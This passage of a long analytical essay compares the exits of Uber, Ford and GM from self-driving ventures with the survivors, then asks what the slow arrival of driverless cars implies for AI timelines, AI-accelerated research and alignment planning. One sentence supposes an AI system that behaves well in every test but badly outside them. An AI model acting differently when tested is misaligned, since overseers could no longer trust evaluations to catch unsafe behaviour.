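Sources differ on how much GM spent on Cruise. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put GM's investment at more than $10 billion since 2016. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* says that GM's filings showed it had invested only $2.4 billion, while Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion. The losses are the better guide to the project's total cost. Over the same years Cruise brought in less than $500 million, so it lost more than $20 for every dollar of revenue. In 2021, GM had told investors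 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

In 2023, Cruise lost $3.48 billion, about seven times what Uber's unit had been spending each year. As well as developing robotaxis, Cruise was running a service that gave up to 10,000 rides a week at its peak, according to its co-founder Dan Kan, and it had planned to expand to more than a dozen cities in 2024. Wessling (2024) reports these figures in *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*, and also that GM put in another $850 million in June 2024. That would have covered only about three months of losses at the 2023 rate, although Cruise had cut its staff since then.

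Six months later, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand it and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". According to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*, Waymo had just opened its Los Angeles service to everyone, and Tesla planned to start a robotaxi business in 2026. GM was also scaling back its plans for electric vehicles, another expensive long-term project.

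To keep some of what it had paid for, GM arranged to raise its ownership of Cruise from about 90% to more than 97% and planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own. The combined team would work on driver assistance first and on fully self-driving private cars later. GM already sold a driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, on more than 20 models. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year.

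GM kept far fewer people than that plan might suggest. In February 2025 it cut about half of Cruise's remaining staff. It then began to rebuild, and hired a new chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, who had co-founded Aurora and earlier run Tesla's driver-assistance programme. GM had given up on robotaxis but was still announcing dates for self-driving technology. In October 2025 it said that drivers of one Cadillac model would be able to look away from the road starting in 2028.

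### The three exits compared

| | Uber ATG | Argo AI | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's exit | December 2020 | October 2022 | December 2024 |
| Known money | $1 billion from outside investors in 2019; spending of about $500 million a year | Ford's $1 billion pledge; Volkswagen's $2.6 billion deal | Operating losses of more than $10 billion |
| Main pressure | Money due to run out in 2021; Uber's own investors wanted a rethink | No new investors; Ford saw no profit for a long time | Cost of expansion; strong competition |
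| What the parent got | 26% of Aurora, in return for the unit and $400 million | Some staff and technology; Ford also took a $2.7 billion write-down | Some staff and technology; an expected saving of over $1 billion a year |
| Next move | Robotaxis from partners | Ford: driver assistance. Volkswagen: self-driving vans | Driver assistance, then self-driving private cars |

### Were the decisions reasonable at the time?

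Uber's decision is the easiest to defend, given what its managers knew in 2020. Its self-driving unit still expected to need several years to finish its safety reforms after the Tempe crash, and it had enough money for about one year. Aurora offered Uber a way to stop paying and still benefit if the technology succeeded.

Ford had a weaker case for stopping because it kept no similar stake. Argo's failure to find investors was limited evidence against the company, since investors had turned against the whole field by then and even a good company would have struggled to raise money. Ford could have paid for a smaller team until the market recovered. But Farley's argument about profit was sound, because no company had shown that driverless cars could make money at scale.

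GM had the hardest choice, because Cruise had already run a driverless service and might have been able to do so again. The decision should have depended on the cost of continuing, the chance of success and the value of a robotaxi business that would probably come second to Waymo, not on the billions GM had already spent.

Suppose GM thought that Cruise needed five more years and had an even chance of success. If continuing cost $1 billion a year, roughly the minimum GM expected to save by stopping, GM would have spent $5 billion and needed a business worth at least $10 billion to break even. At Cruise's 2023 rate of loss, GM would have spent $17.4 billion and needed a business worth about $35 billion. (Both sums ignore the years between the spending and the income.) A reasonable manager could have decided either way, depending on how far Cruise could cut its costs. GM's announcement included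 no estimate of the chance of success or of what second place was worth, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

Farley's forecast is also hard to score because "a long way off" could mean five years or 25. Ford had once given investors an exact year without a probability, and now it gave them no year or probability.

### How the exits look in late 2026

When Uber, Ford and GM quit, they knew that a driverless service was possible somewhere, but they doubted that their own teams could build one soon enough or make money from it. Waymo had opened to the public in Phoenix two months before Uber agreed to sell its unit. By the time GM left, Waymo was also open to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles. These dates don't quite fit the usual criticism that the companies quit shortly before the technology worked.

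A better criticism is that they left while late entrants still had a chance. Two more years of Cruise would have cost GM at least $2 billion, on top of the more than $10 billion it had already lost. Cruise might then have been one of the few companies with both a driverless service and a large carmaker behind it. GM's later hiring and its plans for 2028 show that it still wants much of the technology Cruise was working on.

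The financial evidence supports the decision to leave. Waymo's losses were still large and growing in the autumn of 2026, so Farley's forecast about profits has held for four years. Uber would have spent about $3 billion by now if it had kept its unit going at $500 million a year, and Cruise's 2023 losses suggest that running an actual service would have cost several times as much.

Nobody can know what the three teams would have achieved with the extra time. Uber's exit still looks sensible, despite its trouble with Waymo, because Uber moved an unfinished project off its books and kept a stake that has been worth more than $1 billion in every filing since the end of 2024. Ford avoided four years of costs in an industry whose leader still loses money. GM's exit is the most likely to look like a mistake later, because Cruise was the furthest along. If Waymo becomes highly profitable, GM will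 have given up its best chance of competing with it.

### What survived and what didn't

Of the three companies' stakes, Uber's survived best, because Uber could hold its Aurora shares without paying for more research. Ford's shares in Argo became worthless when Argo closed. GM owned nearly all of Cruise, so once GM stopped the work, it could not benefit from another company's progress.

Individual engineers found new jobs, but the teams broke up. Ford wanted only a few hundred of Argo's 2,000 people. Uber's unit had about 1,200, and Chapman and Hull expected Aurora to gain "hundreds of engineers" from the deal. A team that has worked on one system for years knows why each odd rule is in the software and which faults keep coming back. Much of that knowledge is lost when the members scatter, even if they all stay in the industry.

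Aurora announced that it would use the technology from Uber's self-driving unit to speed up work on its trucks, and GM planned to build on Cruise's work in its private cars. But driving software depends on particular sensors, maps and vehicles, so code written for a city robotaxi needs a lot of changes before it can drive a truck or a family car. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the Uber and Cruise software is still in use.

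Permission to operate was worth almost nothing after an exit. Cruise had spent years getting California's approval for driverless rides, and GM left before Cruise had resumed them. A new GM robotaxi service would have to win over a public that remembers a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. San Francisco distrusted robotaxis enough to sue the state commission that had approved Cruise's expansion, seeking far fewer of them on its streets. If GM changed its mind, it could rehire engineers within months, but regaining permits and public trust would probably take years.

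## How the surviving companies lasted

Waymo, Aurora, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all took longer than they had hoped, but each found a way to keep paying its engineers. Waymo and Zoox had parent companies that were willing to wait, Aurora prioritized trucks, and Motional and Nuro cut much of their staff and rebuilt their software. Tesla and Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, sold products for ordinary cars while they worked on driverless ones. Other companies tried the same things and failed.

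### A parent willing to wait

Waymo took 11 years to get from its start inside Google to a driverless service open to the public in Phoenix. An 11-year runway would have been enough 84% of the time for the hypothetical venture with a median wait of six years. Very few companies can pay for 11 years of research without a product, but Google could fund it from its advertising business.

Waymo raised about $3 billion in its first round with outside investors in 2020, and $2.5 billion in 2021. It did not raise its next round, of $5.6 billion, until 2024, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026). In those three years investors turned against the whole field, and Argo closed after failing to attract new investors. Waymo could operate without new outside money because Alphabet kept funding it.

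In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) cites an earlier report that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of that. If so, outside investors put in about $3 billion, which is a fairly small amount of independent money to support the valuation.

Alphabet does not fund every long-term project indefinitely, so that cannot explain why Waymo survived. Alphabet closed other long-term projects, including Makani (energy-generating kites) in 2020 and Loon (internet balloons) in 2021. In 2023 Waymo itself cut 209 jobs, about 8% of its staff, and set aside its driverless-truck programme to concentrate on taxis.

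Waymo's ridership came late and then grew quickly. The company's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before and about three quarters of all the rides it had ever given. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. In September, Las Vegas became its 15th US city.

Waymo's growth has since slowed in California, its largest market. Hubbard found that Waymo provided 50% more rides there in September 2026 than a year earlier, but 3% fewer in the third quarter than in the second, perhaps because it had stopped using freeways for part of the summer. Its cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

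Alphabet does not publish Waymo's losses separately but includes them in Other Bets, a division that also contains the drone-delivery company Wing and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division's totals are a poor guide to how Waymo is doing, because its revenue rose only 8% while Waymo's California rides rose 53%.

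They do give a rough ceiling. If the whole loss were Waymo's, it would come to about $8.2 billion a year, and the $21 billion that Waymo raised and borrowed in 2026 would cover it for about two and a half years. (Operating losses spread the price of new cars over several years, so the cash could go faster.)

That ceiling is more than twice what GM lost on Cruise in 2023, but Alphabet can bear it much more easily. The Other Bets loss took about 5% off Alphabet's operating profit for the quarter. Cruise's loss in 2023 equaled about a third of GM's net profit.

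Waymo has also started to borrow. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reports that Waymo closed a $5 billion loan in October, having first sought a little over $3 billion. Lenders wanted substantial compensation for the risk. The interest rate is reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, which adds about $260 million a year to Waymo's interest payments.

Apple could easily afford to keep funding its car project, but even a rich parent company needs a reason to continue. It cancelled the project in February 2024, after ten years and, by the New York Times' account, more than $10 billion. Apple's profit in its 2023 financial year alone was $97 billion. Its managers had changed the goal several times, from a car with no steering wheel to one that would reportedly launch in 2028 with only driver assistance. By the time Apple cancelled the project, Alphabet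 was carrying paying passengers in cars with no driver, while Apple had never opened a service.

### Trucks before taxis

Aurora set out to build a driving system for any vehicle. By July 2020, five months before it agreed to buy Uber's self-driving unit, it had decided to launch in trucks first. A freight truck can drive the same highway between two depots every day, so there are fewer streets to map and fewer pedestrians to avoid.

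The task was narrower but still not easy. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) points out that a truck needs far more room to stop than a car and usually travels faster than a taxi. A broken-down truck can block several lanes, and the law requires someone to put out flares or other warnings, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Aurora aimed to launch without drivers by the end of 2023 but didn't until the spring of 2025. Within weeks, Paccar, which made the trucks, asked it to put observers back in the cabs.

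The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026) that Aurora's second-generation trucks, which another manufacturer builds, can run with nobody aboard. By June 2026, Aurora's system had driven 440,000 miles without a human driver across ten routes in the southern United States.

Aurora's fleet is still small. TribLive (2025) reported five trucks in regular operation in late 2025, when the company hoped to have hundreds the following year. TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports 25 trucks in July 2026, with "a couple of hundred" expected by the end of the year. Aurora earned $2 million in revenue in the second quarter and lost $270 million.

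At the end of June, Aurora held nearly $1.2 billion and had used $225 million in three months, as 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports. At that rate the money lasts about 16 months, until the autumn of 2027. The same article describes how Aurora hopes to earn more:

- It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, at a target price of just over $2 a mile. Each truck would have to cover up to 200,000 miles a year, roughly twice what a typical long-haul driver manages.
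- From 2027 it wants customers to buy the trucks themselves and pay at least $0.85 a mile for the driving. At the same mileage, each truck would earn Aurora about $170,000 a year.

At that second price, Aurora would need more than 5,000 trucks to cover its current spending, even if serving them cost nothing. The freight carrier Hirschbach plans to put 500 into service in 2027 and 2028. Aurora has lasted long enough to launch, but it will probably have to raise money again before it can support itself.

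Kodiak, another truck company, survived by choosing an even narrower market. It switched from driving interstate highways to hauling sand for oil and gas wells, where its trucks stay in a confined area. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in late 2025 that one customer was running ten Kodiak trucks with no driver and that Kodiak expected to launch driverless long-haul trucks in the second half of 2026.

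Starsky Robotics kept its scope narrow and spent little, but it still closed in 2020. It planned for its trucks to drive themselves only on highways, with remote drivers handling the streets at each end. In June 2019, nearly six years before Aurora's launch, it ran a truck with nobody aboard on a public highway in Florida. But it had raised only about $20 million in total, which Aurora now spends in eight days, and it could not raise more.

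Starsky Robotics' founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote in *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020) that investors had given the company little credit for its safety work and that AI was improving more slowly than the industry had assumed. He had an obvious interest in blaming outside causes, but a company with several times as much money could have waited for investors to return. The extra time a company gains by spending slowly is proportional to the money it starts with.

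### Selling driver assistance in the meantime

Tesla has sold an option called "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, though in customers' cars it is still driver assistance. Customers therefore pay for full self-driving years before Tesla finishes it. The company also made a profit of about $7 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from selling cars and related business. That income lets Tesla miss a robotaxi date every year without running out of money, which a company with no other product could not do.

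Mobileye, founded in Jerusalem in 1999, sells carmakers the chips and software for features such as automatic braking and lane keeping. Its revenue was about $1.7 billion in 2024. Sales of these products help pay for its work on driverless vehicles, which includes supplying the driving system for Volkswagen's self-driving vans.

Whether driver assistance leads to driverless operation is much less certain. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without the employee. In September 2026 Paxton thought Tesla came closer than anyone to driverless travel on highways, but noted that its cars still didn't arrive empty to pick people up. By then, Waymo had been carrying the public without a driver for almost six years.

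One reason for doubt is how much more reliable the system still has to become. Suppose drivers are happy with a system that needs them to step in once every 1,000 miles, but a robotaxi can make such a mistake only once every million miles. The error rate must then fall tenfold three more times, with each cut adding a nine of reliability. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, that would take between five and seven and a half years. Customers would pay for the product throughout, so sales are weak evidence of how much of that work is done.

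A better assistant can also make its user less careful. Google tested a highway driving system on its own employees in about 2013 and found some of them badly distracted, including one who had fallen asleep. The company gave up on driver assistance and set out to build a car that needs no driver.

The main argument for Tesla's route is the amount of data it produces. Its customers have driven billions of miles with the system on, and a fault that appears once every 10 million miles would occur about 100 times in each billion. Google's early fleet had only a 12% chance of encountering such a fault. Tesla's mileage is a large advantage in finding rare events, if the cars record them in a way engineers can use. It helps less if the remaining failures come from the sensors, because Tesla relies mainly on cameras while Waymo also uses radar and lasers.

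Companies with something to sell can also fail. Haomo, a Chinese company that supplied driver assistance to its backer Great Wall Motor, stopped work in November 2025. Luminar, which sold its laser sensors to carmakers, filed for bankruptcy that December.

### Cutting back and starting again

In 2024 the parts maker Aptiv, one of Motional's two parent companies, decided to stop funding it. Hyundai, the other parent, put in nearly $1 billion, partly to buy some of Aptiv's shares. Motional then cut about 550 jobs, roughly 40% of its staff, paused its commercial rides and delayed its driverless launch to 2026.

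Motional used the pause to change its software. Earlier self-driving systems usually had separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers wrote many of the rules by hand. Motional switched to large neural networks that learn more of these steps together from examples of driving. Its driverless service opened in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, narrowly meeting its revised target.

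Nuro, which two former Google engineers founded to build small delivery vehicles, cut about 20% of its staff in November 2022 and another 30% in May 2023. It postponed production of its own vehicle and began licensing its driving software to other companies in 2024. In 2025 Uber agreed to a plan to put Nuro's software in at least 20,000 Lucid cars over six years. The launch is late, but Nuro is close to opening a passenger service, a market it did not originally plan to enter.

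Both companies gained from waiting because neural networks improved quickly in these years, mostly through work done elsewhere. As a result, a small team in 2025 could do things that a large team could not do in 2020. Waiting is much less useful when a company can get the missing knowledge only from its own testing.

However, staff cuts often came shortly before the end. Argo laid off staff three months before it closed, while it was failing to find anyone to fund the next stage. Cruise lost its funding a year after its cuts. Embark, a truck company, cut about 70% of its staff in March 2023 and was gone within months, after another firm bought it for $71 million. By contrast, Motional made its cuts just as Hyundai was committing new money, and Nuro still had plenty of money from a late 2021 funding round when it made its cuts.

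### Zoox and the Chinese operators

Zoox also had a patient parent company. It was short of cash when Amazon bought it in 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion, well under half of its 2018 valuation. It had chosen an unusually slow route, designing its own vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Amazon waited five years for the first public rides, in Las Vegas, and another year for the first paid ones.

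The Chinese operators are evidence that a company can run a driverless service without spending as much as Waymo. Pony.ai and WeRide started as independent companies in 2016 and 2017, and both run driverless robotaxis. Each lost roughly $300 million in 2024, and their combined loss was less than a fifth of Cruise's in 2023. Engineers and cars cost less in China, and several city governments there have been keen to host robotaxis, so an American company could not simply have copied the two companies' budgets.

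Baidu, the search company, better fits the pattern of a patient parent company. It funds its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, from an established internet business, as Alphabet does with Waymo. Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a scale similar to Waymo's at the time.

### Counting the failures as well

Survivorship bias is the mistake of studying only the cases that lasted. A trait shared by survivors suggests why they lasted only if it is less common among the failures. Even if every survivor had a patient parent company, that would be no evidence that patience helped if the failed companies were just as likely to have one.

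| Approach | Still operating | Closed, sold or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Large parent company | Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Baidu's service | Apple's project, Cruise, Argo AI, Uber ATG |
| Trucks first | Aurora, Kodiak | Starsky, Embark, Locomation, TuSimple's US business |
| Driver assistance on sale | Tesla, Mobileye | Haomo, Luminar (sensors) |
| Large staff cuts | Motional, Nuro | Cruise, Embark |

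No row in the table comes close to separating the surviving companies from the failed ones. Working on trucks seems an especially poor way to survive. Paxton, who lists most of the failed truck companies, thinks they failed even more dramatically than the self-driving car companies of the same period. Waymo and Uber also had truck programmes and dropped them.

The counts also depend on which companies one includes. Of the ten ventures listed at the start, five are still operating and five have ended. Three of the survivors (60%) and four of the failures (80%) had a large parent, so a parent looks slightly harmful. Adding Kodiak to the survivors and Embark, Locomation and TuSimple to the failures brings the share to 50% in both groups (three of six and four of eight). Many small start-ups closed without much press coverage, and few of them had large parents, so a complete list might well show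 that a parent helps.

Having enough money to last through the bad years of 2022 and 2023 is a better explanation for survival. Alphabet, Amazon and Hyundai kept funding their ventures during that time, and Aurora and Nuro had both raised large sums in late 2021, just before investors lost interest. Argo needed new investors during the downturn, as Starsky had in an earlier one. This explanation is nearly true by definition, since a company that runs out of money closes, but it still tells planners that a reserve has to be large enough to cover a downturn as well as the research. A reserve was not sufficient, though, since Apple, GM and TuSimple all stopped with money left.

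The survivors also tended to give up products to protect their main driving software. Waymo dropped trucks, Aurora put off taxis, Nuro shelved its delivery vehicle and Motional suspended its rides. Cruise, by contrast, was planning to enter a dozen more cities when its fleet stopped. Uber is an exception, because it dropped trucks in 2018 but still gave up on cars two years later. The pattern may also be partly an illusion, since a company that lasts longer has more time to drop products.

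## Whether the lessons of self-driving apply to AI

People who doubt short AI timelines often point to driverless cars. In 2018 the cars gave impressive demonstrations, attracted billions of dollars and seemed a year or two from mass use. They took much longer, because a system that usually works is still far from one that people can rely on. AI in general now has impressive demonstrations and even more money behind it, so the doubters expect a similar delay. They are right about the cars, but their conclusion about AI follows only if AI shares the features of driving that caused the delay.

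### The case for the comparison

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that the mood in AI "feels a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018". In 2018, Lee believed driverless cars were about to become a large business, and he remembers being excited when Waymo announced its deal for up to 62,000 minivans.

Waymo was open to everyone in three cities when Lee wrote and in 14 at the start of September 2026, and AI has not slowed down. The comparison also implies shorter timelines than its title suggests. It equates AI in January 2025 with driverless cars in May 2018, 80 months earlier. Adding 80 months to Waymo's public opening in October 2020 gives mid-2027, and adding 80 months to its expansion to 14 cities in September 2026 gives spring 2033. Someone who took the comparison literally would expect AI to replace skilled people in a few narrow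 settings by 2027, and much more widely by 2033.

In late 2025 sceptics added that driving itself was still unsolved, and Karpathy said it was nowhere near done. Waymo had only about 2,000 cars in service that August, despite the minivan deal and another for up to 20,000 Jaguars. The sceptics' explanation was that neural networks cope badly with situations that rarely appear in their training data, which could also be true of other kinds of AI. Drago Anguelov, who has led research at Waymo, called this weakness an open research problem in 2021.

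Waymo has since grown to at least 3,600 cars, and Hubbard reports that September 2026 was its busiest month yet in California. The cars still drive only in mapped areas and get help from remote staff, so driving remains unsolved if "solved" means a car can go anywhere a person can. But Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence that engineers can make neural networks reliable enough for dangerous work, given time and a limited task.

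### Why driving may be unusual

Christiano, who lost the ten-city bet, does not think the delay is much evidence about AI in general. Most driving is easy, and the driver's main job is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard moments. Few jobs depend so heavily on constant vigilance. A programmer, for example, can test a program and fix mistakes before anyone uses it.

Checking an AI system's work before using it can make up for a lot of unreliability, whereas a car can't take back a turn after seeing the result. Suppose an AI system writes a faulty program 10% of the time, and tests catch 95% of the faulty ones. Then only 0.5% of its programs are both faulty and accepted, a twentyfold reduction in failures. That is equivalent to adding 1.3 nines of reliability (log₁₀ 20) without improving the AI.

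The argument is weaker for work that people cannot check easily. Karpathy thinks software in real use resembles driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an AI agent on a small set of real programming tasks. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review.

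A driving system also has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits its size. A chip that draws 36 watts, roughly what Tesla's drew in 2023, uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, or 0.7% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. At the same efficiency, ten times the computing power would use 6.5% and a hundred times would use 65%. Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger, which is much easier in a data centre. More efficient chips ease the limit in cars, but Ford's chief executive still listed it among the unsolved problems when Ford left Argo.

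Christiano argues that driving looks easier than it is because evolution made humans very good at seeing and reacting quickly. He therefore rejects the inference that AI which struggles to drive must be decades from doing science. Events have supported him, since in December 2026 nobody can buy a driverless car, but AI already does some research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

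Insiders' opinions also differed between the two fields. The engineers Christiano asked about driverless cars thought his forecast was far too optimistic. In 2023 he put about 30% on transformative AI (systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert) by July 2033, and the AI researchers he most respected thought that was too low. He chose those researchers himself, and people who work on a technology may overrate it. But the self-driving engineers had the same reason to be optimistic, and they were less optimistic than Christiano.

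Driverless cars are a single case, and forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the length of software task that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was a task that takes a skilled person 24 hours, up from about five hours at the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model had reached about 12 hours by early March. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

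### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike robotaxis, AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, so progress in AI can speed up further progress.

Suppose, following Karpathy's rule, that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and that this is two years at today's speed. Four nines would then take eight years. If AI doubled the speed of research with every completed nine, they would take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75 years. If each nine also needed twice as much work as the one before, the two effects would cancel and the four would again take eight years. The main question is therefore whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

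The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent 11 weeks there in the autumn of 2026, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

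METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

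If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

- Capability depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add together. If they used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute twice as much, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
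- Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the present boost to labour at about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, but self-reports are weak evidence. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but they believed the tools had made them faster.

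### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts in both directions within about a year. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, from about 2027 to about 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median forecast for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

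On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. On that forecast, the earlier formula, V × (1 − F(T)), implies that a safety project finishing at the end of 2027 keeps 35 to 65% of its value.

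METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

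The agreement among those methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them extrapolate from the same recent Anthropic data. A result that had a 4% chance under a model may mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3, and a value that low would remove much of the reason for the new dates. The group's other measurements also suggest slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable targets was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

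Other forecasts give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study from early 2026 by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had gone from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound alike. All of these forecasts predate METR's report, and nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, because it has not yet arrived.

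### Which doubts from 2025 still hold

Several doubts raised in 2025 are now out of date. In August of that year, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI could not yet complete eight-hour software tasks, which he had thought possible by then, and that progress was only somewhat faster than before. About half a year later, a model reached roughly 12 hours. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

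The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a good guide to what AI does for researchers. If Lee's comparison meant that AI would soon stall as driverless cars did after 2018, that has not happened. Karpathy's view that AGI was a decade away is harder to judge because nine years of that decade remain.

Doubts about AI's judgement have held up better. For its update of 20 November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can train a model on millions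 of such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is harder to do for choosing a new research direction.

Test scores can also overstate what AI models do in daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should manage 80% of the time, judging by their test scores, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use them. For the same models, the test-based estimates were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Test scores implied that the best model in September could manage tasks of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure works out at about 12 minutes.

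Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Anthropic's models may also be further ahead. OpenAI's system can complete tasks that take a few days, but these are also a narrower kind of work because they are well defined. OpenAI met its target of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 with that system. People still choose what to work on and which results to trust.

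The comparison with driving is therefore strongest for work that is hard to check. Some alignment research is hard to check because a system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly outside them. AI could speed up work on building powerful systems more than work on making them safe.

### Planning for the wrong date

A car company usually loses more by expecting the technology too early than by expecting it too late, while for an alignment group almost the reverse is true.

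| | Driverless cars arrive early | Driverless cars arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans for early arrival | It is among the first to sell rides | It runs out of money or its parent withdraws |
| Company plans for late arrival | It starts behind its rivals but can buy the technology | It still has money and a team when the cars work |

A company that plans for self-driving cars to arrive early, and is right, has its engineers, vehicles and permits ready when they do. GM would have been in this position if the technology had worked by 2019, as it planned. If the technology arrives late, the spending on these preparations ends the venture, as happened to Argo.

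A company that plans for self-driving cars to arrive late loses customers and profit to its rivals if they arrive sooner, but it can often recover, as Uber is trying to do with its partners' robotaxis. If the cars do arrive late, the cautious company can outlast its competitors. Waymo is the closest example, though it also announced early dates and survived missing them because it had Alphabet's money.

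| | Transformative AI arrives early | Transformative AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Group plans for early arrival | Its tests and safety methods are ready for the systems that need them | It has neglected slower research but has time to change course |
| Group plans for late arrival | Its main work is unfinished when it matters most | Its long projects, students and new fields have matured |

If an alignment group plans for AI to arrive early and it does, the group will have worked on systems much like the dangerous ones and finished in time for developers to use the results. If AI comes late, some of those results will be out of date, and the group will have fewer trained people and less basic theory than it could have had. It can still start the slower work of training people and developing theory then, provided that it still has funding and staff.

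If the group plans for late arrival and AI comes early, its five-year projects may be only half done. More money cannot make up for the lost time, and a serious failure of a very powerful system may be impossible to reverse. If the group plans for late arrival and AI comes late, it gets the best of the four outcomes, because it has had time for research that nobody could have rushed.

A small formula shows how this changes the decision. Let p be the chance of early arrival, E the loss from planning for late arrival when it comes early, and L the loss from planning for early arrival when it comes late. Planning for early arrival is better when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

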